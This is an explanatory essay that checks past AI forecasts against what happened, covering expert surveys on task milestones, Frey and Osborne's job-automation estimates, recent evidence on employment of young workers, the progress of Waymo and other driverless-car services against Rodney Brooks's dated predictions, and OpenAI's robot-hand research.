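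A good score also doesn't prove that the respondents knew which tasks would come first. Most of what the survey got right by 2023 was the overall pace. A forecaster who gave every milestone the same 28 percent chance, enough to expect nine successes out of 32, would have scored about 0.22. Levermore tested the same point by shuffling the forecasts among the milestones at random, and got a much worse 0.31. But shuffling attaches confident forecasts to the wrong tasks, which the Brier score penalizes heavily.

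Other graders disagreed with some of Levermore's verdicts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted the milestone of beating professional testers at all Atari games as met in March 2020, when DeepMind published its Agent57 program. Levermore counted it as unmet three years later. He also marked the high-school essay milestone as unmet, a few months before others accepted it.

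By mid-2026, ten years after the survey, many more forecasts had come due. Applying Levermore's arithmetic to the ten-year probabilities for the eight tasks in the table gives a score of 0.33 if the theorem milestone counts as unmet and 0.43 if it counts as met. Both are worse than the score for answering 50 percent every time. Much of the error comes from laundry, which the respondents gave a 90 percent chance by 2026. If a robot could already match a shop employee at folding laundry, the lower figure would fall to 0.23. The eight tasks are not a fair sample of the 32, so these scores don't replace Levermore's, but they do show that the forecasts look worse on the tasks that best separate robots from software.

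His judgment about the different fields needs two changes. Mathematics, which had no successes by February 2023, has now joined text and code in the lead. Robotics is still behind on tasks that need hands, but the prediction about running was met on time.

### Were robots too early, or mathematics too late?

The median forecasts were too late for mathematics and too early for laundry, and the error on mathematics was larger. AI matched the best Putnam entrants in about a quarter of the forecast time and mostly met the theorem milestone in about a fifth. The laundry milestone was forecast to take 5.5 years but remains unmet after 10.5, nearly twice as long. The LEGO milestone is only months past its median date, and that forecast will look fairly accurate if a robot builds any set in 2028.

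The respondents' forecasts about writing were fairly accurate, contrary to the usual story that experts failed to see language models coming. Those who gave AI an even chance of writing the history essay within 7 years were almost exactly right, and the combined forecast of 9.6 years was only a little late. Respondents expected AI to produce ordinary schoolwork soon and great literature much later, and so far nothing has contradicted the forecast about literature.

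The respondents seem to have used difficulty for people as a guide to difficulty for machines. They gave early dates for folding a shirt, which almost anyone can do, and late dates for winning the Putnam, which few people can do, and publishing in a top mathematics journal, which even fewer can. Moravec had warned against this reasoning for decades, and his paradox predicted progress on these tasks better than the survey did. It was less accurate about running, which animals have been doing for hundreds of millions of years and which a robot mastered about when the respondents predicted.

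How easily a machine can practise a task may explain the results better than evolution does. A program such as Lean can check a proof with very little computing, so developers can train a model on enormous numbers of attempts without a mathematician to mark them. Running is the next easiest to practise, because engineers can simulate legs and hard ground well enough to do much of the training on a computer. Cloth bends in so many ways that it is hard to simulate accurately, so a real robot has to pick up the shirt, fail, and start again in real time. Few people in 2016 could have known how much this would matter, because the methods existed but nobody had yet built a language model worth training this way.

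There is very little evidence about robots to support this explanation. The survey included only three physical milestones, and 28 to 35 people considered each. Only half of them gave years for fixed probabilities, so the 5.5-year figure for laundry may come from about 15 people. It is also unclear whether asking roboticists would have helped. Grace and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, in which roboticists predicted high-level machine intelligence by 2065 and other AI experts by 2061. The machine learning researchers had said 2057 when Grace's group worded the question similarly. But Walsh asked about every task at once, so his survey doesn't show whether roboticists would have been more cautious about laundry.

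### Later surveys

Researchers brought their forecast dates for mathematics and fiction forward sharply within three years. Zhang and colleagues surveyed a similar group in late 2019, after the first GPT models had appeared, and analysed 296 sets of forecasts. The date for the Putnam mathematics competition came forward by 29.3 years, for a bestselling novel by 24.7 and for publishable theorems by 11.9. The 2019 survey asked when somebody would achieve a milestone and make it public, not just when it would be feasible. Because this was a stricter test, the earlier dates are good evidence that opinions had changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest new language models as a possible reason for the change on novels.

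Grace repeated her own survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the two sets of answers in 2023:

| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 2021 | 2027 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | 2027 |
| Win a 5 km race | 2026 | 2032 |
| Simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 |
| High-school essay | 2023 | 2025 |
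| Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 |
| Bestselling fiction | 2046 | 2032 |
| Publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 |

The new group was much closer to the truth than the old one on mathematics but worse on running, where it abandoned a correct forecast four years before the robot arrived. Some of its answers were stranger. It expected AI to write simple Python code in 2025, four years after AI could do so, and to win at poker in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019.

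Alexander had admired the 2016 forecasts until he saw this. His explanation is that experts without a worked-out view pick a number of years that sounds right for the problem's difficulty, whatever the current date. A task that seemed six years away in 2016 would then still seem six years away in 2022. The median forecast slipped by only three years in that time, so this habit could account for about half of what he saw. It also fits the 15 answers of exactly 10 years in the first survey. On this view, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because several medium-sized problems happened to be solved about seven years later. But luck explains the correct forecast about the running robot only in the sense that it could explain any correct forecast.

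The largest of these surveys took place in October 2023, with 2,778 researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported that the forecast date for a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming humans at every task had moved from 2060 to 2047 in a year. The date for automating every job moved from 2164 to 2116. The answers to these two nearly identical questions were still about 70 years apart, after seven years of progress and with nearly eight times as many respondents. The share of respondents who called the problem Russell described very important or among the most important in the field rose from 39 percent in 2016 to 54 percent in 2023.

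One new milestone in the 2023 questionnaire was to choose a famous open problem in mathematics from a list, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and solve it "without more input from humans". The researchers put only six of the 39 tasks, including this one, more than ten years away. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem, does not quite qualify because Alpöge gave guidance. OpenAI's solution of another, on the equations of fluid flow, may come closer. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Even if neither solution counts, a forecast of more than ten years looks far too cautious after three. The six also included another new task, installing the electrical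 wiring in a new house, which no robot has been shown to do.

More recent forecasting surveys have begun to separate software from robots in the question itself. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of when AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record, said 2047. The 2026 panel therefore expected AI to master desk work no sooner than the researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected it to master every task, including physical ones. The panels and definitions differ, but a gap in that direction is hard to explain by anything that happened in AI between the two surveys.

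## Which jobs machines would take first

In the 2016 survey, machine learning researchers mainly answered questions about single tasks. Two Oxford academics, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne, had earlier tried to rank almost every job in the United States by its risk of automation. In September 2013, they estimated that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk. Journalists quoted that figure for the rest of the decade, usually in articles about robots.

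### How 70 labels became 47 percent

Frey and Osborne and a group of machine learning researchers began by judging whether 70 occupations could be automated. They chose the occupations they felt surest about and read the official description of each. They gave an occupation a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if it could not. Taxi drivers, paralegals and fast-food cooks got a 1, while surgeons, clergy and waiters got a 0.

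To extend these labels to 702 occupations, they took nine scores for each one from O*NET, a US government database of what jobs require. The scores stood for three "bottlenecks", or kinds of work that they thought machines would find hard:

- **Perception and manipulation:** finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job involves cramped spaces and awkward positions.
- **Creative intelligence:** originality and knowledge of the fine arts.
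- **Social intelligence:** reading other people's reactions, negotiating, persuading and caring for others.

Frey and Osborne then used a classifier, a program that sorts cases by their resemblance to labelled examples, to find patterns linking the nine scores to the labels. The classifier calculated a value *f* for each occupation and converted it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−*f*). An *f* of 0 gives 50 percent, and an *f* of 3 gives about 95 percent. Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability above 70 percent as high risk, and these employed 47 percent of American workers. Occupations with a probability below 30 percent employed another 33 percent, and those in between employed 19 percent.

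The classifier's estimates could contradict the experts' labels. It gave waiters 94 percent although the group had labelled them 0, and surveyors 38 percent although the group had labelled them 1. Frey and Osborne wanted this because they assumed that some of their labels were wrong. They also trained the classifier on half of the labels and tested it on the other half. Given one occupation labelled 1 and one labelled 0, it ranked the first higher about 90 percent of the time.

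That test shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, not that they were right. If the group had misjudged which jobs would be hard to automate, the classifier would have copied the error to hundreds of other jobs. Frey and Osborne's 47 percent was the share of employment in jobs that machines could do within "perhaps a decade or two". They did not estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate.

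### The bottleneck that protected few jobs

Frey and Osborne wrote that homes were too cluttered for most robots, that machines handled irregular objects badly, and that engineers were unlikely to solve these problems fully in the next decade or two. But they thought companies could often avoid the problems by simplifying the work. For example, Kiva Systems, a warehouse robot company that Amazon bought in 2012, put bar-code stickers on the floor so that its robots could track their location. Builders could make parts of a house in a factory, where conditions vary less than on a building site.

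In the final ranking, needing manual dexterity gave a job little protection from automation. The average dexterity score was 36 in high-risk occupations and only 22 in low-risk ones. Low-risk occupations scored higher on originality (51, compared with 32 in high-risk ones) and on reading people's reactions (51, compared with 37). Frey and Osborne therefore expected the first wave of automation to affect transport, office support and factory production. Progress would then slow while engineers worked on dexterity, which would protect repair workers for a time, and creative and social jobs would be automated last.

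Forecasters expected machines to take creative and social work last. A program could easily produce something new, but nobody could define a good joke or painting precisely enough to code. Conversation required a huge stock of common sense that people find hard to put into words, and computers did badly at it even when it took place entirely in text. Language models got around both obstacles by learning from human writing instead of relying on people to spell out these standards and common sense.

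Frey and Osborne wrote that large databases of code might eventually let algorithms learn to write programs from a person's specification. But their classifier did not score jobs on how much training data they produce, and it gave developers of software applications a 4 percent chance of automation.

### How a probability became a robot

Popular writers turned the estimate into a story about robots. strategy+business' *Best of Multimedia* introduced an interactive chart of the results by mentioning *The Second Machine Age*, a 2014 book by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, and asking "who exactly will robots put out of work?" Rapp and O'Keefe's *Ready for a Robot Co-Worker?* (Fortune, 2017) invited readers to find out how likely their own jobs were to be automated. Mic's *Here Are the First Jobs Robots Will Take Over, in One Chart* listed chemical engineers and editors among the safe occupations.

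"Robot" in these articles often meant any kind of automation. Telemarketers had the highest probability of automation of all 702 occupations, and replacing one requires only software and a telephone line. Some of the coverage acknowledged this. The World Economic Forum's *The 20 jobs that robots are most likely to take over* (2015) described machines as taking both blue-collar and white-collar work. Much of Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots*, a bestseller that year, was about software that could do office jobs. But a reader who saw only the headlines would have pictured physical robots doing manual work.

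The most alarming predictions were about manual workers. *How Long Before You Lose Your Job to a Computer?*, DeKorne's article in a magazine for builders, reproduced a chart that listed construction labourers and carpenters among the "disappearing jobs". The article described nurses, teachers and police officers as safer because their work needs compassion and moral judgment. DeKorne added remodelers to this safer group, along with anyone who has to negotiate with building inspectors.

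Brooks criticized the same chart in September 2017, when it appeared on the financial news site MarketWatch. It seemed to show the number of grounds and maintenance workers in the United States falling from 1 million to 50,000 in 10 to 20 years. Brooks called the claims "ludicrous" and pointed out that no robots were doing those jobs and that nobody had realistically demonstrated one that could. He also objected to predicted losses of 90 percent or more in other jobs that require a person to be on site.

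Henrik Lindberg, who drew the chart, calculated the figure of 50,000 by applying Frey and Osborne's probabilities to the number of people in each job in 2016, as Visual Capitalist's *Visualizing the Jobs Lost to Automation* explained. Frey and Osborne gave landscaping and groundskeeping workers a probability of 95 percent, and 5 percent of a million is 50,000. But the 95 percent was the estimated chance that machines could do the whole job, not the share of workers they would replace. Lindberg's method also assumed that employers would buy every machine that worked.

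Brooks's argument has a weakness, because a technology can go from nothing to wide use in 20 years. In 2013, for example, no program could write a good school essay. Frey and Osborne could also have cited the household robots that already mowed lawns and cleaned gutters. But groundskeepers do many other tasks, and in 2026 Anthropic still listed pruning trees among those AI could not do.

Other specialists had disagreed about the same workers before Brooks did. Michael Chui of the consulting firm McKinsey, which ran its own study of automation, found that wages were a poor guide to which jobs machines could do. The World Economic Forum (2015) reported that file clerks could lose much of their work, while landscapers, maintenance workers and home health aides were "pretty resilient". The economist David Autor expected machines to have difficulty with jobs at both ends of the pay scale. Business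 Insider illustrated Autor's view with two tasks that call for intuition: writing a paragraph, which software can now do, and straightening up an apartment.

Estimates of how many jobs were at risk varied as much as the rankings. In 2016, economists working for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that only 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk. They looked at what individual workers did instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike. MIT Technology Review's *Every study we could find on what automation will do to jobs* (2018) concluded that the forecasts were "all over the map".

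### A cook, a data entry clerk and a programmer

Researchers now estimate which jobs language models affect by breaking each job into tasks. In a widely used method from 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues scored a task 1 if a language model alone could let a person do it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that speedup also required extra software, and 0 otherwise. The scores measure exposure, meaning what a model could help with. They don't measure whether anyone uses a model for the task or whether an employer needs fewer people as a result.

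In March 2026, Anthropic published a measure that counts a task only if a language model could speed it up and people often use Claude for it at work. Tasks that people hand over completely get full weight, and tasks they do with Claude get half. For example, a clerk who spends half the week on work that Claude does alone, a quarter on work done with Claude's help and a quarter on work done without it has a coverage of 50 + 12.5 + 0 = 62.5 percent.

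The table lists this measure and the 2013 probabilities for three occupations. The last column gives approximate changes in employment, based on US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts.

| Occupation | Probability of automation, 2013 | Tasks covered by Claude, 2026 | US employment, 2012 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant cook | 96% | 0% | Up about 40% |
| Data entry keyer | 99% | 67% | Down about a third |
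| Computer programmer | 48% | 75% | Down about 60% |

Cooks and programmers have swapped positions in the rankings, while data entry keyers are near the top on both measures. The fall in programmer employment is weak evidence of AI's effect, because most of it came before ChatGPT, and over the same period the number of software developers, who do much of the same work under another title, rose from about 1 million to 1.7 million.

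Anthropic also found that use lags far behind exposure. Language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of the work in computing and mathematical jobs, but Claude covered 33 percent. A model could speed up the approval of prescription refills, for example, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it. The usage figures cover only Claude, which programmers use heavily, so they may overstate programming's lead and miss work that people do with other models.

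Evidence of job loss was even harder to find. Anthropic used a monthly government survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the 30 percent who had no coverage. The gap between the groups had barely changed since late 2022. The method could detect a difference of roughly one percentage point, which was enough to detect a white-collar recession but not a small loss of jobs.

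### Young workers and the 2026 payrolls

The most detailed evidence of an effect on employment concerns people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, which cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote *The Second Machine Age*, and his colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to language models and tracked employment by age.

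The study found no general loss of jobs. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

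This gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because young workers in exposed jobs quit or lost their jobs at a rising rate. In customer service, one of the exposed occupations, employment fell among the youngest workers but was stable or growing among older ones, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks to Claude from those in which they mostly work alongside it. Employment of the youngest workers fell where people handed over tasks, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in such use, but did not fall in the same way where people worked alongside Claude. An explanation based only on interest rates or the end of a hiring boom would not predict this difference.

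Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations tend to employ graduates, and controlling for this halved the relative decline in the most exposed fifth, from 18 points to 9. Exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic and were already losing that advantage before ChatGPT appeared, though the decline continued well past the level before the boom. Between 2022 and 2024, a national survey showed a gap of about 2 points, with a margin of error that included zero, compared with about 13 points in ADP's records.

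A general slowdown in hiring could also explain part of the gap. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start work at 22 or later and depend on employers hiring then. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. According to SIEPR, other researchers have found that hiring of young workers for exposed jobs also weakened in Britain from 2022. In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of workers in 11 exposed occupations to official employment records and found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or working hours. Their surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before agents such as Claude Code appeared.

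### How far the order reversed

Frey and Osborne predicted in 2013 that automation would fall mainly on badly paid workers with little education. Anthropic found the opposite pattern for exposure to language models. The most exposed quarter of workers earned 47 percent more on average than workers with no exposure, and 17.4 percent of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed group. Frey and Osborne's ranking gave writers and authors a 4 percent chance of automation, but they work with text, which language models handle best.

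The ranking was more accurate for clerical work. Frey and Osborne put most office support in the first wave, and by Eloundou's method, language models could speed up 90 percent of it. Social intelligence has also remained a bottleneck to automating face-to-face work. For example, a model can grade homework for a teacher, but it can't manage the classroom.

These measures cannot show what will happen to manual jobs. A cook's score is zero because cooks rarely use Claude for their work, and it would still be zero if robots replaced cooks. Restaurants employ more cooks than they did in 2012, which counts against the forecast so far, but the forecast's two-decade period runs from 2013 to 2033.

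Actual job losses have not followed either order. Employers have kept experienced programmers and clerks while hiring fewer beginners. The 2013 method could not have predicted this division by age because it gave everyone in an occupation the same probability of automation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people learn from books and written procedures, and complements knowledge they gain through practice. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on book learning, but that pattern was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for the share of college graduates.

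## Driverless cars and Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

Frey and Osborne's group labelled taxi driving as fully automatable in 2013, and over the next few years carmakers and technology companies promised to automate it by particular dates. Many people in the 2010s expected a driverless car to be the first powerful AI they would meet. Driverless taxis arrived years late, in a limited number of cities, and with people helping them remotely.

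### Promises and deadlines

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said in September 2012 that you could "count on one hand the number of years" until ordinary people could experience driverless cars. By 2017 Google's project had become a separate company, Waymo, and selected residents of the Phoenix suburbs were riding in its cars with a safety driver at the wheel. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020. That was about three years later than the five years Brin had allowed, which still makes his prediction one of the more accurate ones.

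In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have a "high-volume, fully autonomous" vehicle in a commercial ride-hailing or ride-sharing service in 2021. In 2021 its test cars still carried safety drivers, and in 2022 Ford stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing the software.

In April 2019 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, promised "one million robo-taxis" for the following year, at much lower prices than Uber's and Lyft's. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021), Rodney Brooks reported that there were none. By then Musk had promised "level 5" autonomy for 2020, meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions, and then full autonomy for 2021.

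Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. According to Brooks, Musk said in October that the Austin fleet would grow to 500 cars that year, but by November he was talking about doubling it to about 60.

Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about driverless cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he counts none of those as fulfilled, even late. He uses his own strict definition of a driverless car, so a more lenient judge might count some as fulfilled late. But companies have kept some modest promises. Waymo said it would add Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and did so, then named five more cities for 2026 and opened in all of them.

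### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Brooks answered the optimists with a list of predictions dated NET (no earlier than), BY or NIML (not in my lifetime). He promised to grade the list every January until 2050, when he will be 95. In the original post, he wrote that his milestones for driverless cars were "not about demonstrations, but about viable sustainable businesses".

A NET prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the given date, so it is still correct if the event happens much later or never. A BY prediction is wrong only if the event hasn't happened by the given date. Brooks gave only one of his car predictions both labels, so each of the others could be wrong in only one of these ways.

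The table combines his January 2026 scorecard with *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), a July update in which he graded some predictions before they came due. The last column shows the result if cars that can request help from a remote person still count as driverless.

| Prediction for the United States | Date | Brooks's verdict | If remote help is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
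| Driverless taxis in one major city, with fixed stops and limits on hours and weather | NET 2022 | Correct | Correct: Cruise began charging for night rides in San Francisco in 2022 |
| Wider services in 10 major cities | NET 2025 | Correct | Correct: Waymo passed 10 in 2026 |
| Services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | NET 2028 | Correct, called early | Very likely correct |
| Pick-up and drop-off anywhere within part of one major city | NET 2032 | "Hemming and hawing" | About eight years too late |
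| A freeway lane for driverless cars only | NET 2021 | Correct | No such lane exists |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | NET 2027, BY 2031 | First date correct, second in "grave danger" | No city has done it |
| Electric cars reach 30 percent of sales | NET 2027 | Correct, but too optimistic | Not relevant |

Brooks concluded in January that his predictions had held up "pretty well" but that he had been a little too optimistic overall. Electric cars made up less than 8.5 percent of American sales in 2025, although some readers in 2018 had thought he was absurdly pessimistic about when they would reach 30 percent. He had also expected that by 2025 people would be using conversational programs that remembered long-term context. He counts this as a miss because language models have no lasting memory of their own, though ChatGPT has been able to keep notes on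 its users between conversations since 2024.

Brooks's dates for driverless cars were more accurate than his reasoning. He expected cities to adapt to the cars with special lanes, marked stops and districts closed to human drivers, but nobody built these. Waymo's cars drive in ordinary traffic on streets that have hardly changed, which is why the service in San Francisco came much sooner than he expected.

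His forecast of AI's "next big thing" was also more accurate about the date than the content, since he did not foresee language models. He did not recognise their importance even when GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, appeared, and in his 2021 scorecard he classed it among the year's "overhyped stupidities". He had originally predicted something "beyond deep learning", but language models are deep learning on a very large scale, so the prediction, read literally, has not come true yet.

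### Does he grade himself too kindly?

Brooks uses the label "hemming and hawing" when something looks like an event he had predicted for much later, but he thinks it falls short of what companies promised. He applies it to Waymo because people can intervene remotely. Gwern, the essayist who predicted that agents would displace tools, called the criticisms of Waymo "absurd to the point of dishonesty" in *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a Hacker News discussion. Another commenter objected that Brooks could still refuse to call the cars self-driving even if they needed help only once in 1,000 miles. A third thought the NET dates were too easy to meet, and someone replied that they were a counterweight to executives who had promised far more.

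A year later, in a discussion copied on the site frontpage, a critic accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" and gave a second example. Brooks had refused to count small four-legged robots towards a prediction about navigating a cluttered home, partly because they were unsafe near children, though the prediction had not mentioned children.

In January 2019, before Waymo had a public driverless service, Brooks wrote that driverless meant no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". He therefore did not invent the rule about remote people to explain away Waymo's success. But Waymo's remote staff only answer queries from the car or tell it which way to go while the car does the driving, so the 2019 rule probably doesn't exclude this arrangement.

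Brooks's original test of a sustainable business gives him a better defence. Waymo had revenue of about $350 million a year at the end of 2025, but it has not shown that the taxis make money. Remote staff add to its costs, though they need not make the taxis unprofitable. As one reader pointed out, factories still needed operators after automation, but they gained a great deal once each operator could run eight machines.

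Nobody outside Waymo knows how many cars each of its remote workers can look after. Brooks reports a belief that robotaxis request help every few miles, while one of his critics had heard that Waymo's cars go more than 100 miles between requests. The critic who complained of rules lawyering cited reports to California's regulator that showed Waymo driving about 10,000 miles per "disengagement" in 2024. But a disengagement is a return to full manual control, so the count excludes cases where a car requests advice and then drives on.

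### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut spread across much of San Francisco and put the traffic lights out. By nightfall, stopped Waymos were blocking busy intersections. Human drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop.

Waymo said three days later that its cars were designed to follow this rule and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But the cars sometimes requested a "confirmation check" from a person before going ahead. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waited in the road for answers.

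Suppose 50 remote operators can each answer one request a minute from driverless cars. If 40 requests arrive each minute, the cars wait only briefly, but if 60 arrive, the queue grows by 10 a minute and reaches 300 cars after half an hour. Remote help costs little because cars normally need it at different times, but during a power cut many need it at once.

Waymo paused the service and had its cars pull over, then brought them back to their depots in waves. It also promised a software update that would give the cars information about an outage so that they could cross "more decisively". Brooks infers that Waymo had too few people on duty, and objects that it solved the problem by removing a safety check. Whether that is reckless depends on how often staff had told a car not to go. If they almost always let the car go, the check did little except delay it, but Waymo has not disclosed the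 figure.

Brooks lists two other groups besides the remote advisers. Customer agents talk to passengers, and gig workers earn around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Waymo has also trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers to deal with its cars. Brooks worries that after an earthquake these people would be busy, and the phone network that the gig workers rely on might be down.

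Waymo's service still had problems in 2026. Brooks reports that the company took its cars off freeways in May after several safety incidents, and that the cars caused hours-long traffic jams across the north of San Francisco on 4 July, when crowds came to see the fireworks.

### Taxis and trucks in late 2026

Waymo has still grown quickly. It began the year in five cities and reached 14 in September, when it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Denver will test how well the cars cope with regular snow. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

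Waymo's fleet grew from about 1,500 cars in May 2025 to roughly 4,000 in October 2026. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the plans for targets of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Meeting the first target would require the fleet to double in about ten weeks.

Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). At the end of 2020, it was aiming for 100 rides a week in suburban Phoenix. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) counts more than 1,200 Waymo cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, so the California cars averaged at most about 24 rides a day each. But they drove nearly half their miles without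 a passenger, which adds to costs and traffic.

In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a study in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* of 56.7 million miles traveled without a human driver. They found 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than they would expect from human drivers in the same places. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, and the distance was too short to reveal much about deaths, since American drivers average roughly one death for every 80 million miles. The data end in January 2025, before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public.

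Waymo has few rivals in the United States. General Motors' Cruise was the early leader in San Francisco. GM suspended the service in 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and closed it in December 2024. Amazon's Zoox operates in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. In July 2026 Brooks still did not count Tesla, because its taxis had a human driver inside or in a car following behind. In China, Baidu runs a service on a similar scale to Waymo's. It reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025.

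Driverless trucks are further behind. In October 2016 Otto, which Uber had just bought, sent a truckload of beer 120 miles down a Colorado highway while the driver sat in the back of the cab. Uber closed its truck programme less than two years later, and Waymo shelved its own in 2023 to concentrate on taxis. Aurora, a driverless-truck company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer.

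### Demonstration, product, mass use

The beer truck was a demonstration, and Aurora started a commercial service more than eight years later. Driverless cars took much longer to get from demonstration to public service. In 1987 a van built by Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich drove itself for 20 kilometres on a public freeway at 90 kilometres an hour, while the people inside kept their hands off the controls. Brooks rode in one of Google's cars on a Californian highway in 2012. The first driverless service for the public opened in 2020, 33 years after the van's drive and eight years after Brooks's ride.

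A driverless taxi has to deal with street conditions that a demonstration can avoid, because the makers of a demonstration choose its route and day. In November 2025 a Waymo came down the steep hill outside Brooks's house while a delivery driver was taking a nine-foot load off a truck. The car tried three times to squeeze past, and Brooks stood in its way each time. It eventually turned round, probably after a remote worker told it to. Brooks thought any human driver would have understood the situation at once.

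Paul Christiano, who correctly expected powerful AI to come from existing methods, misjudged this interval. Starting in 2016, he repeatedly bet at even odds that driverless ride-hailing would be available in 10 American cities by July 2023. It took about three years longer. In *self driving car bets*, a review of these losses, he suggests that a 30 percent chance would have been more reasonable, but that 10 percent would have been about as unreasonable as 60. He thinks the technology and regulations were mature enough that the exact date depended on many chance events, including the pandemic.

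In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that people often confuse the speed of research with the speed of deployment. He thinks even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread, and that hardware takes longer. Language models are a large exception among software, since they reached hundreds of millions of people within a few years, on phones and computers those people already owned. Waymo, by contrast, has to add cars to serve more passengers at once.

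Driverless cars are now a real product but are still far from mass use. Brooks's 2018 figures imply about 260 million cars in the United States, so Waymo's 4,000 are about one in 65,000. If Waymo's fleet doubled every year, it would take a little over nine years to reach 1 percent of that total. However, a taxi carries far more passengers in a day than a family car.

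## OpenAI's household robot and today's humanoids

A household robot has to pick things up, grip them firmly enough and put them down unbroken. Engineers have found this much harder to automate than driving, which doesn't require handling objects. OpenAI, for example, started out with robots, gave them up for language, went back to them, and disbanded its robotics team for the second time in November 2026.

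### Three goals and a robot hand

In June 2016, OpenAI published plans that listed the household robot alongside two software projects: an agent that understood language and a single agent that could play a wide variety of games. The founders expected progress on any of the three to help the others. They also considered robotics a good testbed for AI in general.

Reinforcement learning takes a very large number of attempts, and a real robot hand is slow, expensive and easy to break. OpenAI therefore trained its robot hands in simulation. In 2018 it trained a five-fingered hand called Dactyl to turn a block to a requested position, and in October 2019 it showed a hand of the same type solving a Rubik's cube.

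The system in OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) used two neural networks. One estimated the cube's position from camera images, and the other moved the fingers. Ordinary software chose which face to turn next, so the networks learned to handle the cube but not to solve the puzzle.

A simulation never matches reality exactly. A network that practises on one simulated cube will come to depend on that cube's exact weight and slipperiness, and will fail with a real one. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) addressed this problem with a method called automatic domain randomization. Training starts with one fixed version of the hand and cube. Once the network does well enough, the software widens the range of some property, such as the cube's size or its friction against the fingers, and draws a new value from that range for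 each attempt. As the network improves, the software widens the ranges further. By the end, the network has practised on so many different cubes that it can handle the real one as another variation.

VentureBeat put the total practice at 13,000 simulated years. Irpan (2019) noted that the learning used no data from the real hand. The hand could still cope with conditions that were not part of its training, such as a rubber glove, two fingers tied together and a researcher prodding it with a stuffed giraffe.

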